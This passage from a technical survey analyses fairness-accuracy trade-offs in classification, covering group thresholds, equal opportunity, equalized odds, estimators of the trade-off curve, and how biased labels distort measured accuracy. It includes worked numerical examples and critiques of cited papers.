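Suppose the unconstrained rule has the higher TPR in group 1. In a population of N people, rejecting someone in group 1 with probability s adds 2s − 1 expected errors and lowers the group's TPR by s/(Npπ₁), where p is again group 1's share of the population. The error rate therefore rises by pπ₁(2s − 1)/s per unit of TPR. Selecting someone in group 0 with a probability below ½ raises it by (1 − p)π₀(1 − 2s)/s per unit. Setting both costs equal to λ and solving for s gives the rule that Sharma and colleagues state:

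- in group 1, select if f*(x, 1) ≥ 1/(2 − λ/(pπ₁));
- in group 0, select if f*(x, 0) ≥ 1/(2 + λ/((1 − p)π₀)).

In the example with uniform probabilities, where base rates are 60% and 40%, a threshold of 0.5 for both groups gives true positive rates of 78.1% and 60.9%. Thresholds of 0.562 and 0.429, respectively, bring both rates to 71.3% and raise the overall error rate from 28.75% to 29.3%.

The true positive rates differ at first because f* depends on the base rate as well as on the evidence about the individual. Someone from a group with a low base rate needs stronger evidence to reach a probability of ½, so using ½ as the threshold for every group misses a larger share of that group's positives.

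### The price of each criterion

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy than equal opportunity because both error rates must match. Hardt and colleagues describe the solution with ROC curves, which plot the highest true positive rate a score can achieve at each false positive rate. A rule that satisfies equalized odds has the same two rates in both groups, so its true positive rate can be no higher than the lower of the two groups' curves at that false positive rate. Matching those rates in the group with the higher curve may require making some decisions at random, which discards information from the score.

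The table compares the lowest possible error rates in the three examples from the previous section. The groups are equal in size, and every rule may use the sensitive attribute.

| Requirement | Actual income known | Uniform probabilities | Working hours known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.75% | 22% |
| Equal opportunity | 0% | 29.3% | 24% |
| Equalized odds | 0% | 29.3% | 30% |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 30% | 26% |

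With perfect information, demographic parity is the only criterion that reduces accuracy. With working hours as the only other feature, equalized odds reduces accuracy the most, and the most accurate rule that satisfies it always predicts "no". For men, no rule based on hours can have a true positive rate more than 2.25 times its false positive rate (90% against 40%), and equalized odds imposes the same limit on women. Since 30% of the population are high earners and 70% are not, each percentage point of false positive rate adds 0.7 points of false positives and at most 0.3 × 2.25 = 0.675 points of true positives, so predicting "yes" for anyone raises the error.

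Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as A. They assumed a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of the highest possible profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

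Dai and Xiao cite this paper as evidence that equalized odds and equal opportunity can reduce accuracy by a negligible amount. The credit results do not support that reading well, since the lender loses 7% of the profit under equal opportunity and 20% under equalized odds. They do support the weaker claim that the size of the loss depends on the criterion. The working-hours example shows that the ranking in the credit data does not always hold.

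### When one group's outcomes are harder to predict

Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute this to separability, which is how well the features distinguish people with the outcome from people without it. They measure separability by Chernoff information, which approximates how fast the lowest achievable error shrinks as the classes move apart. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart, Chernoff information is d²/8.

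In their example, half of each group is qualified, and the only feature is an exam score. Qualified people's scores follow N(4, 1) in both groups. Unqualified people's scores follow N(1, 1) in group 0 and N(0, 1) in group 1, so the separability is 1.125 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The most accurate thresholds lie halfway between the means, at 2.5 for group 0 and 2 for group 1. They select 93.3% of the qualified people in group 0 and 97.7% in group 1.

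Because qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups, equal opportunity requires the same threshold for everyone. The table shows three choices, assuming the groups are the same size.

| Thresholds | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2 (no constraint) | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 for everyone | 9.1% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 2.5 for everyone | 6.7% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
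| 2.32 for everyone | 7.0% | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Each group already had its own best threshold, so any change makes predictions less accurate for at least one group. A threshold of 2 preserves group 1's accuracy but adds many false positives in group 0. Raising it to 2.5 preserves accuracy for group 0 instead, but rejects more of the qualified people in group 1. The compromise with the lowest overall error is 2.32.

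Dutta and colleagues prove a general version for groups in which half the people have the outcome. The best rules satisfy equal opportunity if and only if the groups have equal separability. They compare approximate exponents of the false negative rates, so groups with equal separability may still have somewhat different false negative rates. When base rates differ, the threshold effect described earlier adds to the conflict.

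Better features can reduce the accuracy lost by equalizing error rates. Another theorem in the paper states that a new feature increases a group's separability exactly when it helps predict the outcome beyond the existing features. If group 0 takes a second test, with independent scores of N(2, 1) for qualified people and N(1, 1) for the rest, its lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. The paper attributes the lower separability of disadvantaged groups to biased measurement, an explanation that a later section examines.

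### Equal error rates without any correlation

Accuracy parity compares the groups' overall error rates, and here unequal predictability alone determines the price. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a bound for any non-negative loss. Let b be a group that makes up a share p_b of the population, and let e_b* > 0 be its error under the best possible rule. Let ε be the error elsewhere divided by the error in b. Theorem 1 states that the overall error of any rule is at least

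- ε e_b* if ε ≤ 1;
- ε(1 − p_b) e_b* if ε > 1.

In the proof, the overall error equals e_b[p_b + (1 − p_b)ε], where e_b is the rule's error in group b and is at least e_b*.

Suppose the lowest possible error is 20% in a group that makes up 30% of people and 5% for everyone else. Without a constraint, the lowest overall error is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. Since no rule can bring the first group below 20%, equal error rates require an error of at least 20% for everyone, more than double the unconstrained overall error. Keeping the full bracketed expression from the proof gives a tighter bound than the published one unless ε = 1.

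| Error elsewhere ÷ error in the hard group | Lowest overall error | Than's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 17.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.25 | 23.5% | 17.5% |

This limit holds even when Y and A are uncorrelated. Suppose that half the people in the hard group have a probability of 0.8 and half 0.2, while among everyone else half have 0.95 and half 0.05. Both base rates are 50%, so the correlation is zero, and the lowest possible errors are 20% and 5%, as before. The unconstrained rule selects half of each group, so requiring demographic parity does not increase the error. Equal opportunity raises the overall error from 9.5% to 14.5%, and equal error rates raise it to 20%.

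The increase to 20% comes entirely from deliberate mistakes about people outside the hard group. Predictions for the hard group do not improve, which is a strong argument for collecting better features for that group instead of enforcing equal error rates with the existing features.

The theorem limits accuracy parity and similar comparisons of average loss, such as the gap in mean squared error. Than also lists demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases, with the selection rate or an error rate as the loss, but the theorem does not apply to them because e_b* is zero for each of these losses. Always predicting "no" reduces the selection rate and the false positive rate to zero, and always predicting "yes" reduces the false negative rate to zero.

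A companion theorem replaces e_b* with the lowest error that a given class of models can reach in group b. If a linear model cannot represent a curved relationship in that group, more data will not remove the limit, but a more flexible model may.

### Learning from a finite sample

Than's remaining theorem concerns noiseless data, where some rule predicts every outcome correctly in both groups. For any learning method and any sample size n, there is a noiseless distribution on which the expected ratio of the error outside group b to the error inside it is at least ¼. The analyst sets a floor c on the ratio's denominator to avoid division by zero.

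In the proof, everyone in group b has outcome 0. The people outside b are divided into at least 2n equally likely types, and a coin flip sets the outcome of each type. A sample of n people misses at least half the types. The method can only guess the outcomes of those types, so on average it is wrong about at least a quarter of the people outside b.

This is a worst case because the outcomes of similar people are completely unrelated, which is rarely true of income or loan repayment, and because the number of types grows with the sample. The theorem does not imply that errors persist on a fixed distribution as data accumulates.

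It is also weak evidence that disparity is unavoidable, because a lower bound of ¼ does not rule out a ratio of 1, which corresponds to equal error rates. Than suggests that small groups suffer because samples contain few of their members, but the construction places all the difficulty outside b, whatever the size of b.

Than also concludes that strict limits on the ratio can require exponentially many samples. The argument uses a lower bound of (1 − p_b)c/4 on the worst-case overall error, which seems to allow a small error only if c is small. But the construction already gives a bound of (1 − p_b)/4 for every c. No sample size makes the worst-case error small, with or without a fairness requirement, so the exponential sample requirement does not follow.

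## Estimating the trade-off curve from data

Tracing the exact trade-off curve with the group thresholds from the earlier sections requires knowing each person's outcome probability. Nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the curve. Most train one fairness method at several settings and plot the error and gap of each model. The plot shows only what that method achieved, and another method may do better. On Adult, Sequential Fair Projection was 76.9% accurate at a parity gap of 3.8 points, while Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network was 83.4% accurate at a gap of 3.2 points. A better method could therefore have avoided most of the eight-point loss of accuracy under Sequential Fair Projection.

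A trained model gives only an upper bound on the curve, because the lowest achievable error at a given gap, e*(δ), can be no higher than the model's error at that gap. Showing that the data impose a limit requires a lower bound, an error that no method can go below. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the position of the true curve depends on the population, the decision maker's utility and the fairness measure, but not on the design of the algorithm. Under some fairness measures, the best rules include upper thresholds, which favour people with lower probabilities of success.

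Early measurements all gave upper bounds on the accuracy that must be lost to achieve fairness, because a better method might have lost less. For example, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) adjusted each feature until it had the same distribution in both groups, and tested this repair on the Adult dataset and on German Credit, a far smaller set of loan records.

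### One network for the whole curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate the smallest gap that a class of models can reach at each level of accuracy. This is the same trade-off curve, with accuracy held fixed instead of the gap. Their method requires X, Y and A for training, plus a separate calibration sample.

Training minimizes cross-entropy plus λ times a smooth version of the gap. Ordinarily each λ requires its own network. You Only Train Once (YOTO) instead gives the network λ as an extra input and draws it at random during training, so a single network learns to minimize the loss for every λ. The user then moves along the trade-off curve by changing that input. YOTO took about 105 minutes, while most of the competing methods needed 85 to 100 minutes for each of 40 models.

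The calibration sample supplies confidence limits. Suppose it shows that a model is at least 84% accurate and has a gap of at most 5 points. Then a gap of 5 points is achievable at 84% accuracy, however badly the network was trained. With a sample of n people and a permitted failure rate α, one standard margin for accuracy is

√(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

At α = 5%, the margin is 1.9 points when the calibration sample is a tenth of the Adult records and 5.5 points when it is a tenth of the COMPAS defendants. The proof assumes that λ is fixed in advance, so someone who tries ten values on the calibration sample and keeps the best needs a margin about 27% wider.

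The lower limit is harder to establish, because a smaller gap may be possible even if one network fails to reach it. The formula subtracts Δ, the unknown difference between the network's gap and the smallest possible one. Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training two ordinary models and taking the largest margin by which either beats the YOTO network. This changed the limits for 2 of 12 curves, both on Adult. They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training set grows, but only for a model that exactly minimizes the gap on the training data at a required accuracy. Gradient training does not guarantee such a model. If all the trained models share a weakness, the lower limit will be too high and the procedure will not detect the error.

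The limits are still useful for identifying weak methods. Across four datasets and three fairness measures, 45% of the results from adversarial training were worse than the upper limit, compared with 35% from a post-processing method, 21% from a method that reduces the problem to reweighted classification, and 2% from separately trained networks with a fairness penalty. Almost no results fell below the lower limit.

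### Probabilities and group labels only

Sharma and colleagues' estimator takes only each person's group and probability of the outcome. It doesn't require the features or the recorded outcomes.

1. Split the people at random into two samples.
2. Pick a λ, estimate the group shares from the first sample (and the base rates, for equal opportunity), and compute the two thresholds.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second sample. A selected person with probability s adds 1 − s expected errors, and a rejected person adds s. The selection rates give the parity gap.
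4. Raise λ if the gap is still too large and lower it if the groups have changed places. Each trial halves the interval that can contain the right λ.

In the earlier example with uniform probabilities, λ lies between 0 and 0.5. The search for the λ that leaves a gap of 5 percentage points starts with 0.25 and then 0.125, which both overshoot parity. The next value, 0.0625, leaves a gap of 9.4 points, 0.094 leaves 1.6, and 0.078 leaves 5.5. The search converges to 0.08, where the error is 29.55%.

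For a fixed λ, the estimated error and gap converge to the true ones, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many people. These guarantees don't cover the search, because it uses the data to pick each λ. Sharma and colleagues point out that a grid of values fixed beforehand avoids the problem. Their theory also assumes that no large share of people has exactly the same probability, which isn't true in the working-hours example or when the probabilities are averages of a few human votes.

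The bigger risk is poorly calibrated probabilities, since the estimator never compares them with outcomes. In the working-hours example, 60% of people with long hours are high earners. Suppose an overconfident model estimates this share at 90%. The estimated error without a constraint is then 10% instead of 22%, and the estimated increase in error from exact parity is 16 percentage points instead of 4. An underconfident model has the opposite effect, so real methods may appear to beat the estimated limit.

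For the Adult dataset, Sharma and colleagues used the probabilities from a logistic regression. The estimated curve lay below those of three competing methods for both parity and equal opportunity. A fourth method, MIFPO, had an even lower curve under parity, which they attribute to MIFPO optimizing a different, looser bound. Even if the regression is well calibrated, the estimated curve is the limit only for rules that use the regression's score and sex. A model that extracts more information from the same features could go below it.

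### Optimizing the error rates directly

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, optimize directly over four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates of each group, rather than over classifiers. Given the test set's base rates and group shares, accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and the fairness gaps are absolute differences between such sums. Finding the highest accuracy at each permitted gap is then an easy convex problem.

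Chai and colleagues keep the estimate realistic by capping accuracy. Overall accuracy cannot exceed that of ordinary training, and accuracy within a group cannot exceed the best that ordinary training achieves for that group, whether trained on that group alone or on everyone. The resulting frontier for equalized odds is almost flat, so they conclude that equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

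The accuracy ceilings are too loose to support that conclusion. In the working-hours example, they are 72% for men, 84% for women and 78% overall. A true positive rate of 36% and a true negative rate of 96% in both groups would reach all three ceilings, so the frontier shows no loss of accuracy. But at a false positive rate of 4%, no rule based on hours can have a true positive rate above 9% for men, and enforcing equalized odds raises the error from 22% to 30%.

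The same problem affects demographic parity. With these ceilings, exact parity requires no loss of accuracy whenever the groups' unconstrained error rates add up to more than the base-rate gap. On Adult, the baseline's overall error of 14.8% implies that these rates sum to at least 22 points, which exceeds the base-rate gap of 20. Chai and colleagues report a noticeable fall in accuracy as the parity limit tightens, but the published constraints cannot produce one on Adult.

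Their retraining method, by contrast, produces actual models. It freezes all but the last layer of a trained network, reduces the network's features to two dimensions, and adds an indicator for each group. It then estimates how the two features are distributed in each combination of group and outcome, and chooses new weights and a separate constant for each group to maximize accuracy minus λ times the gap. The separate constants act as group thresholds, so the rule needs A to make a decision. The retrained models provide upper bounds on the error.

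### The limit from the labels and the limit from the features

A predictor can lose accuracy because the target Y is associated with the sensitive attribute A, or because the features X contain too little information. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, separate these causes with two curves. The first, the label-space limit, is for predictors that may use Y and A themselves, so it depends only on their joint distribution. The second, the data-space limit, is for predictors that may use only X.

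With two groups and a yes-or-no target, the label-space limit for parity needs no training at all. It follows from the bound on summed errors:

e*(δ) = min(p, 1 − p) · max(0, |π₁ − π₀| − δ).

On Adult, the label-space limit is an error of about 5.4% at a demographic parity gap of 3 points. Chai and colleagues' retrained network has an error of 16.4% at that gap, so at least two-thirds of its error has causes other than the difference in base rates. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space limit is zero error, because a perfect predictor satisfies both.

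The data-space limit does require training. The team's estimator, U-FaTE, passes images through a neural network and then through a kernel encoder, which produces R. The objective is to maximize

(1 − λ) Dep(R, Y) − λ Dep(R, A),

where Dep is a kernel measure of dependence related to HSIC. For the criteria based on error rates, the second term measures dependence among people with the same outcome. With the network held fixed, the best encoder is the exact solution of an eigenvalue problem. U-FaTE alternates between solving for the encoder and updating the network, then trains a classifier on R and repeats everything for other values of λ. For the label-space curve, Y and A join the inputs.

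One test predicted sex from the FairFace photographs, with seven racial groups as A. Under demographic parity, the data-space estimate was 94.4% accuracy at a gap of 3.1 points, while the best of three competing methods reached 93.3% at 5.8 points. The label-space estimate was 100% at 3.1 points. This implies that the base rates barely differ, so better recognition of faces would help more here than a better fairness method. On CelebA, with high cheekbones as Y and combinations of sex and age as A, the two curves for the error-rate criteria differed by about 20 points of accuracy when the permitted gap was large and about 40 when it was small.

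U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated both curves on all available records, without a separate test set. They also evaluated more than 1,000 pretrained image models. A few surpassed the data-space curve on FairFace, which they attribute to the extra data used to train those models. However, the models still predict from the photograph alone, so extra training data can bring them closer to the true limit for those photographs but cannot change it. Only more information about each person can do that. The models that surpassed the curve are therefore evidence that the estimate was too pessimistic.

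### A certificate that a representation is suboptimal

Sometimes one only wants to know whether a given representation can be improved. For a yes-or-no target, Zhao and colleagues derive a test from two points that some representation can reach if X determines both Y and A. One is independent of A and lacks |π₁ − π₀| · H(A) of the information about Y. The other determines Y and reveals only I(A; Y) about A. Randomizing between the two reaches every point on the line that joins them, so a representation on the wrong side of this line is suboptimal. That is the case if

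I(A; R) / I(A; Y) + H(Y | R) / (|π₁ − π₀| · H(A)) > 1.

Counts of Y and A give the base rates, H(A) and I(A; Y). It is harder to estimate I(A; R), the information R reveals about the group, and H(Y | R), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once R is known. When R has a limited number of possible values, estimates from sample frequencies work, and the probability of a false certificate falls exponentially with the sample size. When R is a long vector of numbers, researchers often use a classifier's cross-entropy in place of H(Y | R). This can only overestimate H(Y | R), so it makes R look less informative about Y than it is.

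The table applies the test to four representations of Adult. The information is in bits, and the last column follows from the published figures.

| Representation | Information about Y | Information about A | Left-hand side of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 | 6.3 |
| Linear representation | 0.171 | 0.109 | 6.5 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 | 5.8 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.068 | 5.2 |

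Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four representations are strictly suboptimal. However, their test assumes that the features determine income exactly, and on Adult they don't. The uncertainty H(Y | X), in bits, is at least twice the lowest possible error rate. If that error rate is above 9%, the second term of the test exceeds 1 for every representation, including the full set of features. The unconstrained models described above have errors of about 15%, so the test would probably reject any representation. Comparing the four is still useful, because both neural networks hold more information about income and less about sex than the two simpler representations.

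### Measured losses on benchmarks

Chai and colleagues averaged their demographic parity results over three runs. The correlations follow from the base rates, and the CelebA correlation is approximate.

| Dataset, target and groups | Correlation of Y and A | Accuracy, ordinary training | Parity gap, ordinary training | Accuracy, retrained | Parity gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income, sex | 0.22 | 85.2% | 17.7 | 83.6% | 3.0 |
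| COMPAS, re-offending, race | 0.12 | 65.6% | 22.9 | 64.2% | 1.3 |
| CelebA, attractiveness, sex | 0.4 | 82.7% | 18.6 | 81.2% | 2.9 |

The accuracy loss is 1.3 to 1.5 points on all three datasets, although the correlation varies more than threefold. On Adult, the loss is about a sixth of the network's advantage over always predicting "no". The lottery described earlier would be at most 77.6% accurate at the same gap. Retraining for equalized odds, measured by the sum of the two gaps, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on Adult and COMPAS and by 1.1 on CelebA. It reduced the sum from 21–39 points to 1–3. Accuracy fell further in a three-way prediction of drug use with race as A, from 70.6% to 66.5%, as the parity gap went from 26.3 points to 5.7.

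The Adult figures are less certain because the paper reports 65,123 records, which is exactly the usual 48,842 plus a second copy of the 16,281 in the official test file. This may only be an error in the description, but if the experiment used a random split of a file with those duplicates, about 40% of the test records would also have been in the training data.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, from June 2026, lets users change the permitted gap after training. The method learns features for which the outcome probabilities cluster near the thresholds for exact parity, then applies a separate threshold to each group. The paper scores each method by hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–gap plane that the method's results match or beat on both measures. On CelebA, the method scored 0.82, compared with 0.73 for thresholds on an ordinary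 network. On Adult, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, with standard deviations of 0.04. FairBiNN, which must be retrained for every setting, scored higher on COMPAS and on a second set of photographs. Transformed features contain no more information than the originals, so any gain over ordinary thresholds reflects better training and does not change the best achievable trade-off. Hypervolume depends on a chosen reference point and cannot be converted into points of accuracy lost.

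In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the training data until Y and A are uncorrelated. They pick random members of the favoured group who have the favourable outcome and relabel them as members of the other group. In the first example, relabelling 14 of the 40 high-earning men as women would give both groups a base rate of 30%. A second procedure searches for further adjustments to counter proxies. Across ten tasks and six types of model, the approach reduced the parity gap by 46.9% and the gap in true positive rates by 51.0% on average, without a large loss in overall performance.

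About half of each gap therefore remained. Relabelling changes only column A, so a model that doesn't use A would learn the same thing as before. It also doesn't change the correlation among the people the model will be used on, so the trade-off curve for them stays the same.

### How small groups, selection and weak baselines mislead

Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, 50 of them in the smaller group, and a rule selects 30% of each group in the long run. The true gap in selection rates is zero, but the measured difference has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Because the gap is the absolute value of this difference, positive and negative errors do not cancel, and the measured gap will average 5.3 points. Having ten times as many people in the larger group would barely reduce the error. The problem is worse for equal opportunity, which counts only people with the outcome. If the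 smaller group has ten such people, each one changes that group's true positive rate by 10 points.

Estimated thresholds are also less reliable for small groups. Sharma and colleagues prove that a certain sample size is sufficient for parity. For a given λ and precision, the main term in that sample size is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the group's share of the population, so it is 625 times as large for a group that makes up 10% of the population as for one that makes up half.

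Noise of this kind can change the ranking of methods. Taufiq and colleagues tested one model on two random samples of COMPAS data. The model's fairness gaps were visibly larger on one sample at accuracies between 62% and 66%, and a reader who saw only the two curves might have thought they came from a good method and a bad one.

Selecting models by their test results makes the selected models look better than they are. With 1,000 test people, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 1.1 points. If someone measures 20 equally good models on separate samples of this size and reports the best, it will look about 2 points better than it is, on average. A shared test set reduces this bias, because the models tend to make the same mistakes, but does not remove it. A frontier drawn through the best test results of many models has the same bias. Choosing the models on validation data and then measuring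 the chosen ones once on fresh data avoids it.

Comparisons between papers also depend on how much effort went into the competing methods. YOTO matched or beat nearly every alternative in the experiments of Taufiq and colleagues, but it had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on all four datasets in the June 2026 paper. According to that paper, a YOTO network typically has to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to perform as well, so network size or tuning could explain the contradiction. The disparity measured before any correction also differs between papers. For attractiveness on CelebA, Chai and colleagues report an uncorrected parity gap of 18.6 points, while Shkabrii and colleagues measured 52.8 on what appears to be the same task. A method that starts at 18.6 points has far less disparity to remove than one that starts at 52.8, so their losses of accuracy cannot be compared.

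## Whether the trade-off comes from the world or from the data

Every loss of accuracy reported so far was measured by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records contain more mistakes about one group than about another, a rule can look less accurate and still make better decisions. As before, Y is the recorded outcome, and T is the true one.

Suppose an employer uses a test result to predict who is qualified for a job, and the target Y comes from old performance ratings. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and the test works equally well for both groups. But past supervisors rated 40% of the qualified women as unqualified.

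| Group | Test result | People | Qualified | Qualified on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | strong | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Men | weak | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Women | strong | 60 | 45 | 27 |
| Women | weak | 40 | 5 | 3 |

According to the records, only 45% of the women with a strong result are qualified, so the most accurate rule selects the men with a strong result and no women. If the rule must select men and women at equal rates, the most accurate one selects everyone with a strong result.

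| Rule | Selection rates, men and women | Error against the records | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a strong result | 60% and 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Everyone with a strong result | 60% and 60% | 28% | 20% |

Equal selection rates raise the error measured against recorded outcomes by 3 percentage points but lower the error measured against true outcomes by 15. The recorded base rates differ by 20 points between groups, so the base-rate-gap bound on error is positive for recorded outcomes. It is zero for true outcomes because their base rates are equal.

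Even without any constraint, a rule that could not use sex would select everyone with a strong test result, because 60% of them are recorded as qualified. This works only because the test result doesn't reveal sex. With proxies for sex like those in the Adult data, such a rule could also learn the supervisors' mistakes.

### Experiments with known true labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that fairness researchers often name biased labels as a source of unfairness when they design a method, but then score the method against the same labels.

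The standard datasets have no true labels, so the team simulated them. One set of experiments used entirely artificial data. Another treated the re-offending records in COMPAS as the truth, subsampled the test data so that both groups had the same re-offending rate, and generated biased labels from the true ones. The team trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the biased labels and compared their F1 scores, which fall with both false negatives and false positives.

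The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels, as in earlier research, but they did better when scored on the true labels. Their advantage on the true labels grew with the amount of label bias.

The result depends on the assumption that T is independent of A, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". When they left the actual difference in re-offending rates in the COMPAS test data, enforcing parity lowered accuracy even on the labels they treated as true, and raised it only once they added enough label bias. They acknowledge that the argument can look circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find that fair predictions are closer to it. They answer that fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, because random predictions also satisfy parity.

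The team also distorted the training sample by making people with a positive outcome less likely to come from the protected group. The two methods that enforced parity on this sample overcorrected and favoured the protected group. The team's own method kept selection rates nearly equal by penalizing unequal predictions on a separate, unlabelled sample from the undistorted population. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits these experiments and concludes that reweighing, one of the two methods that overcorrected, does address selection bias but not label bias.

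Results from simulated labels apply to real data only if the simulated bias is realistic. *ABCFair* (2024) instead uses SchoolPerformance, a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels. When they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness, and the methods with the better trade-off on biased labels did worse. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from a single dataset.

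### When a constraint recovers the best rule

In the hiring example, the supervisors' mistakes did not depend on the test result, so a rule's recorded true positive rate is the same as its actual one. Selecting everyone with a strong result gives a rate of 90% for both groups (45 of 50 men and 27 of 30 women on the records). This is the most accurate rule on the records that satisfies equal opportunity, and it is also the best rule for the true outcomes.

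False positive rates don't have this property. The recorded rates are 30% for men and 47% for women, because the records list 18 of the selected women as unqualified when they are in fact qualified. Enforcing equalized odds on the records would therefore exclude the best rule.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training with equal opportunity can recover the Bayes-optimal predictor under certain models of bias, including those where a disadvantaged group has noisier labels or too few positive examples. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to other distributions, again with conditions on the amount of bias. The hiring example needs such a condition too, because if the supervisors had recognized fewer than a third of the qualified women, the rule that satisfies equal opportunity and is most accurate on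 the records would select nobody.

Label bias also affects calibration. A score calibrated on the records assigns 0.45 to women with a strong result, although 75% of them are qualified. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that enforcing fairness on label-biased data necessarily leaves group scores miscalibrated with respect to the true labels.

### Ideal distributions

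Dutta and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and that the features are at fault. In their exam example from the section on equal error rates, a threshold of 2 for everyone satisfies equal opportunity, but it is not the most accurate threshold for group 0, where unqualified people score 1 on average and qualified people score 4.

Dutta and colleagues also prove that there are always ideal distributions for which the fair rule is the most accurate. In this example, moving the average score of group 0's unqualified members from 1 to 0 is enough. The threshold of 2 then has an error of 2.3% in group 0, down from 9.1%. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal, unbiased data.

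The theorem gives this conclusion little support because it proves that such distributions exist without showing that they describe real people. The paper also notes that they are not unique. Average scores of 1 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.5 would work equally well. A similar construction can even justify an unfair rule. A threshold of 3 for group 0 would reject 16% of its qualified members, yet it is the most accurate threshold if the ideal averages are 1 and 5.

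### Correcting the measured error

Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the trade-off arises partly because researchers fail to distinguish what they observe from what they want to measure. In Liou's model, people come from an unbiased distribution, and noise that depends on their group then corrupts their labels. Because the noise is uncertain, the method is minimax, meaning that it guards against the worst case. Liou shows that this amounts to minimizing the observed risk minus a correction with an explicit formula, so the method needs only the biased data.

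The hiring example shows how such a correction works in the simpler case of a known noise rate. The records count the selection of an unrecognized qualified woman as an error and her rejection as correct, and in truth it is the other way round. So

true errors = recorded errors − (unrecognized people selected − unrecognized people rejected).

If supervisors miss 40% of qualified women, there are two unrecognized women for every three recognized ones. That adds 20 qualified women, 18 with a strong result and 2 with a weak one. Selecting everyone with a strong result produces 56 recorded errors, but 18 of those are correct selections and the 2 women with weak results are wrongly rejected, so the true number is 56 − 18 + 2 = 40. Selecting only the men produces 50 recorded errors, but it also wrongly rejects all 20 unrecognized women, so the true number is 70 and the correction reverses the ranking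 of the two rules.

In experiments on semi-synthetic data, Liou's methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution, compared with unconstrained training. These experiments test whether the methods work under the assumed kind of bias, so they cannot establish that a real dataset has it.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

The records in the hiring example fit two populations. In one, 50 of the 100 women are qualified and supervisors missed 20 of them. In the other, 30 women are qualified and the ratings are correct. Equal selection rates lower the error from 35% to 20% in the first population and raise it from 25% to 28% in the second. Both populations produce the same records, so collecting more records of this kind would not help tell them apart.

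Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that the relationship between true and recorded labels is usually unknown, and that the true labels are difficult to learn without further assumptions. According to Dutta and colleagues, Jiang and Nachum assume that the biased labelling is as close as possible to the true one, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Wick and colleagues assume equal true base rates, and Liou assumes a particular form of noise.

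Data can rule out some assumptions. Suppose the test works equally well for both groups and the supervisors' mistakes don't depend on the test result. Then the ratio of the share of women recorded as qualified to the share of men recorded as qualified should be the same at every test result. In the example, the ratio is 0.6 for both strong results (45% against 75%) and weak results (7.5% against 12.5%). If the ratio varied, at least one assumption would be wrong, but a constant ratio doesn't confirm the assumptions, because a real difference in qualification could produce the same pattern.

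Confirmation has to come from outside the records. For example, the employer could have new assessors examine a random sample of the women without seeing the old ratings. But this works only if the new assessors do not share the supervisors' bias.

The argument from biased labels is strongest when Y is only a proxy for what the model is meant to predict. COMPAS is meant to predict re-offending, but Wick and colleagues note that its labels cover only two years and miss every crime that the police don't detect. In Adult, the target is income itself. If an employer underpays a woman, her recorded income may be unjust, but it is still what she earned. A lender who wants to predict income would lose accuracy by ignoring the difference between men's and women's incomes, whatever caused it.

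### Samples with the wrong group shares

A dataset can have correct labels but the wrong proportion of each group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical model trained at academic hospitals, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, then used in a region where it makes up 30%. They assume that the features and outcomes within each group have the same distribution in both places.

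Ordinary training then minimizes the wrong average error. If one model has to compromise between two groups with different patterns, it gives too little weight to the minority. A fairness constraint may move the model towards the minority's pattern and appear to improve accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan separate the effects with an identity:

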